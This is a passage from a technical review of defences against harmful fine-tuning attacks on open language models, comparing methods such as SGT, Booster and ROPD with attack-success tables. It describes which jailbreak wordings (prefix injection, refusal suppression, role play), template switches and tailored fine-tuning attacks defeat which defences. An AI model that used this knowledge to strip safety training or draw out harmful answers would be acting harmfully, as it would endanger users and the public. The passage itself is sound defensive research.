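*A Few Steps Further* gives some idea of what a longer attack might do. It tested six defences, including Vaccine, Booster and SDD but not SGT, on four open models. The attack used LoRA to fine-tune each model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

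One defence, VAA, kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, although that model had lost a good deal of general ability before the attack began. So harmfulness doesn't always rise to the undefended level. But SGT's results on Qwen look much like the start of the usual rise, and a test with several thousand examples would be more informative than another comparison at 500.

SGT reduces general ability only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, and further training on ordinary data raised it to 75.7%. RepNoise lowered accuracy to 51.6%.

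### Why the second stage might work

Shin and colleagues attribute the protection to "geometric inertia". They propose that training moves harmful requests into a region of the model's internal states already dense with safe behaviour, and that small updates cannot easily move them out. As evidence, they compared each model's internal states before and after harmful fine-tuning, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. SGT scored 0.88, Vaccine 0.61 and Booster 0.09.

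These scores fit SGT's good results but not those of the other defences. Booster's internal states changed the most, yet it was the second-safest method on this model at each stage of the attack. Vaccine's changed much less, but it was far less safe. Stable internal states may help SGT, but they aren't necessary for resisting the attack, and in Vaccine's case they weren't enough.

Removing or replacing parts of the method gives better evidence. Matching the teacher only at the last layer raised the rate at 300 steps from 8.4% to 19.6%. Using randomly chosen safe answers instead of the refusals as the target raised it to 25.8%.

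A version with a fixed trigger, which Shin and colleagues call "Backdooralign", reached 35.8%. They conclude that arbitrary tokens form a fragile link that harmful fine-tuning easily overwrites. This is reasonable for open weights, but it is weak evidence about BackdoorAlign in its intended setting, where the provider controls both the fine-tuning run and later use. Shin and colleagues don't say whether the trigger was present when they tested this version.

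### Jailbreak wording and a tailored attack

No test of SGT uses one chat template for harmful fine-tuning and another afterwards. This is a significant gap, given how much the template mattered in Jiang and Pan's experiment. *A Few Steps Further* also cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which changing details such as the prompt template or the random seed overturned the published conclusions about two similar open-weight defences, RepNoise and TAR.

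The closest experiment to a template test uses 25 versions of a set of harmful requests, most with jailbreak wording. SGT let through 8.0% overall, compared with 27.3% for Booster and 59.1% for the undefended Qwen model. Shin and colleagues don't say whether they ran this test before or after harmful fine-tuning.

Some of the results behind the average differ widely. The paper labels its detailed results as percentages, but they match the overall rates only if read as counts out of 60 requests, so the table shows them converted on that basis.

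| Wording | No defence | Booster | SGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 93% | 90% | 12% |
| Refusal suppression | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| "Evil confidant" role play | 87% | 30% | 67% |
| One combination of several tricks | 5% | 0% | 38% |

SGT did very well against prefix injection and refusal suppression, two of the templates that defeated BackdoorAlign and PTST in Jiang and Pan's test. It did much worse than Booster against the role-play template, and worse than no defence against one combination of tricks. The good results on the first two templates aren't comparable with Jiang and Pan's, because Jiang and Pan's attacker had fine-tuned the model on the same template used in the attack.

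Shin and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at SGT's mechanism. They trained a harmful soft trigger that makes the model begin its answers by agreeing, then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while pushing it to behave as if that trigger were present. After 100 steps, 0.2% of SGT's answers to BeaverTails were unsafe, compared with 50.8% for Booster and 49.0% for Vaccine.

However, this attack was not always stronger than ordinary fine-tuning. Against RepNoise, it produced 3.8% unsafe answers, while ordinary fine-tuning produced 25.2% in the same number of steps. Ordinary fine-tuning had also not yet affected SGT at 100 steps. An attacker who adapted to SGT and trained for longer would be a harder test.

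### Repair with two teachers

Guo and colleagues consider a victim who fine-tunes a model on someone else's dataset to teach it a skill, such as writing database queries. The dataset also contains harmful requests with compliant answers. The fine-tuned model learns the skill, which the victim wants to keep, but it no longer reliably refuses harmful requests.

Their method, routing-based on-policy distillation (ROPD), repairs such a model after fine-tuning, whereas BackdoorAlign and PTST are fine-tuning-stage defences. It belongs here because its experiments independently vary the templates used in the attacker's fine-tuning, the defender's repair and the final test.

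ROPD has two frozen teachers. The original model shows how to refuse, and the compromised model shows how to do the task. The student starts as a copy of the compromised model and trains on a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary task examples. The source of each example decides which teacher to imitate. At token *t*, the target probabilities are

$$q_t(\cdot) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if the example is a harmful request} \\ \pi_{\text{task}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if the example comes from the task} \end{cases}$$

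Here π_safe is the original model and π_task the compromised one. The student's own probabilities are *p*ₜ. A model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so to save computation the loss compares only the *K* tokens that the teacher considers most likely, and lumps the rest together:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } K} q_t(v)\,\big[\ln q_t(v) - \ln p_t(v)\big] \;+\; q_t^{\text{rest}}\,\big[\ln q_t^{\text{rest}} - \ln p_t^{\text{rest}}\big]$$

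The sum covers those *K* tokens, and "rest" is the total probability of all other tokens. Training minimises the average of ℓₜ over tokens and examples.

Suppose *K* = 1 and the original model gives a 90% probability to "I" as the first word of a refusal, while the compromised model gives it 5%. The loss is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4, and it falls to zero when the student also gives "I" a probability of 90%. On a task example, the student starts as an exact copy of its teacher, so the loss is zero at first and rises only if the repair disturbs the skill.

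In "on-policy" distillation, the student normally learns from text it has written itself. The algorithm printed in the paper instead takes all its examples from a fixed dataset, so the name is somewhat misleading.

Using a compromised model as a teacher did little harm in a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Replacing it with a clean model trained only on the task raised accuracy from 60.7% to 69.2%, but also raised the ASR slightly, from 20.1% to 25.3%. With no task teacher, accuracy was 56.3% and the ASR was 23.0%.

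### Repairing in the wrong template

Guo and colleagues compared ROPD with four earlier methods. SSRD, from *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025), pulls the fine-tuned model's representations of harmful requests back to the original model's. RESTA, from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria, 2024), adds a "safety vector", the original weights minus those of a deliberately unsafe copy. Soft-SFT, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, uses a fine-tuning loss that keeps the first tokens of each answer close to the original model's. Rollback, from *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), copies a small subset of weights back from the original model, then undoes some of these changes to preserve performance on the task.

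The main experiments use the model's own chat template, a minimal one, and a special one that the attacker writes. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a task and 1,500 harmful examples. A larger Qwen model then judges the fine-tuned model's answers to 700 other harmful requests.

The table covers Llama-2-7B-Chat after an attack that used its own chat template, with SQL queries as the task. Each cell gives the ASR, with task accuracy in brackets, both in percent. Without repair, the attacked model had an ASR of 62.1% and a task accuracy of 61.1%.

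| Method | Repaired and tested in chat template | Repaired and tested in minimal template |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 1.7 (0.0) | 18.6 (0.0) |
| SSRD | 3.1 (58.2) | 46.3 (48.1) |
| RESTA | 6.3 (60.0) | 53.1 (3.6) |
| Soft-SFT | 6.3 (35.8) | 49.9 (0.0) |
| Rollback | 30.9 (58.8) | 28.9 (41.1) |
| ROPD | 2.4 (62.6) | 28.3 (56.6) |

The ASR rose from 3.1% to 46.3% for SSRD, from 6.3% to 53.1% for RESTA and from 2.4% to 28.3% for ROPD when the repair used a different template from the attack. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch, but the test template also changes between the two columns, and even the original model is much less safe in the minimal template. In that template, ROPD's ASR is about 10 points above the original model's, and RESTA's is more than 34 points above it.

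Another ROPD experiment separates the two effects by always testing in the chat template, which the attacker used. It also varies the amount of repair data.

| Examples used for repair | ASR, repaired in chat template | ASR, repaired in minimal template |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 17.6 | 41.6 |
| 1,500 | 2.4 | 35.6 |
| 3,250 | 9.3 | 32.9 |
| 6,500 | 1.8 | 26.0 |

This is much better evidence that the repair template matters. With 1,500 examples, repairing in the right template brought the ASR down to 2.4%, while the wrong one left it at 35.6%. More data narrowed the gap, but the wrong template still left the ASR at 26.0% with more than four times as many examples. The middle column rises from 2.4% to 9.3% and then falls to 1.8%, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

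Repair can carry over to another template when the attack did less damage there. In one experiment, after an attack in the minimal template, the model answered 62.7% of harmful requests in that template and 26.6% in the chat template. Repairing it in the minimal template lowered the rates to 20.1% and 2.4%, both close to the original model's.

Knowing the attacker's template doesn't guarantee a good repair, either. When the attacker used the specially written template on Llama 2 and the defender repaired the model in that same template, the ASR was 62.1% after RESTA and 87.0% after rollback, compared with 65.0% without repair. Yang and colleagues had reported that rollback lowered the rate from 33.25% to 1.74% on average across 125 models, so something other than template mismatch must have caused the poor result here.

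Guo and colleagues recommend repairing the model in its own chat template, whichever template the attacker used. With ROPD, this gave attack success rates of 2.1% to 2.4% on Llama 2, 5.1% to 5.6% on Gemma-2-9B and 6.6% to 11.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. However, the tests also used the chat template, so they don't show whether an attacker who had used a different template could still get harmful answers by switching back to that one.

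### Changing the template after repair

In the last test, the attacker uses Llama 2's chat template, and the defender correctly uses the same one to repair the model. The repaired model then receives harmful requests in all three templates. Guo and colleagues describe this as a malicious user rewriting the system prompt. Users can't do that on a hosted service, so the test mainly concerns people who run the model themselves. The table gives the ASR.

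| Method | Chat template | Attacker's special template | Minimal template | Minimal template, rise over original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 1.7 | 0.9 | 18.6 | – |
| ROPD | 2.4 | 0.9 | 19.7 | 1.1 |
| SSRD | 3.1 | 1.1 | 22.3 | 3.7 |
| RESTA | 6.3 | 0.6 | 24.1 | 5.5 |
| Soft-SFT | 6.3 | 5.9 | 36.4 | 17.8 |
| Rollback | 30.9 | 2.3 | 42.3 | 23.7 |

The original model already answered 18.6% of the requests in the minimal template (first row), so most of the rate that remains after ROPD, SSRD or RESTA was there before the attack. For ROPD, the increase over the original model is about eight requests out of 700. Guo and colleagues interpret the rates after repair, from 19.7% to 42.3%, as a limit on every kind of repair, but only soft-SFT and rollback left much of the attacker's damage in place.

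Switching to the special template, by contrast, did not make any method less safe, so changing the template isn't harmful in itself. The result seems to depend largely on how well the original model refused under the new template.

This also weakens Guo and colleagues' explanation of why ROPD works. They argue that the original model's tendency to refuse is largely independent of the template, so a student can learn it in one template and apply it in others. But Llama 2's own rates vary from 0.9% to 18.6% across templates, and Gemma 2, before any attack, answered 2.4% of requests in its chat template and 49.9% in the special one. After an attack and a repair that both used the special template, Gemma 2 answered only 9.3% there. The loss function alone doesn't explain why the student became much safer in that template than the teacher it was meant to copy.
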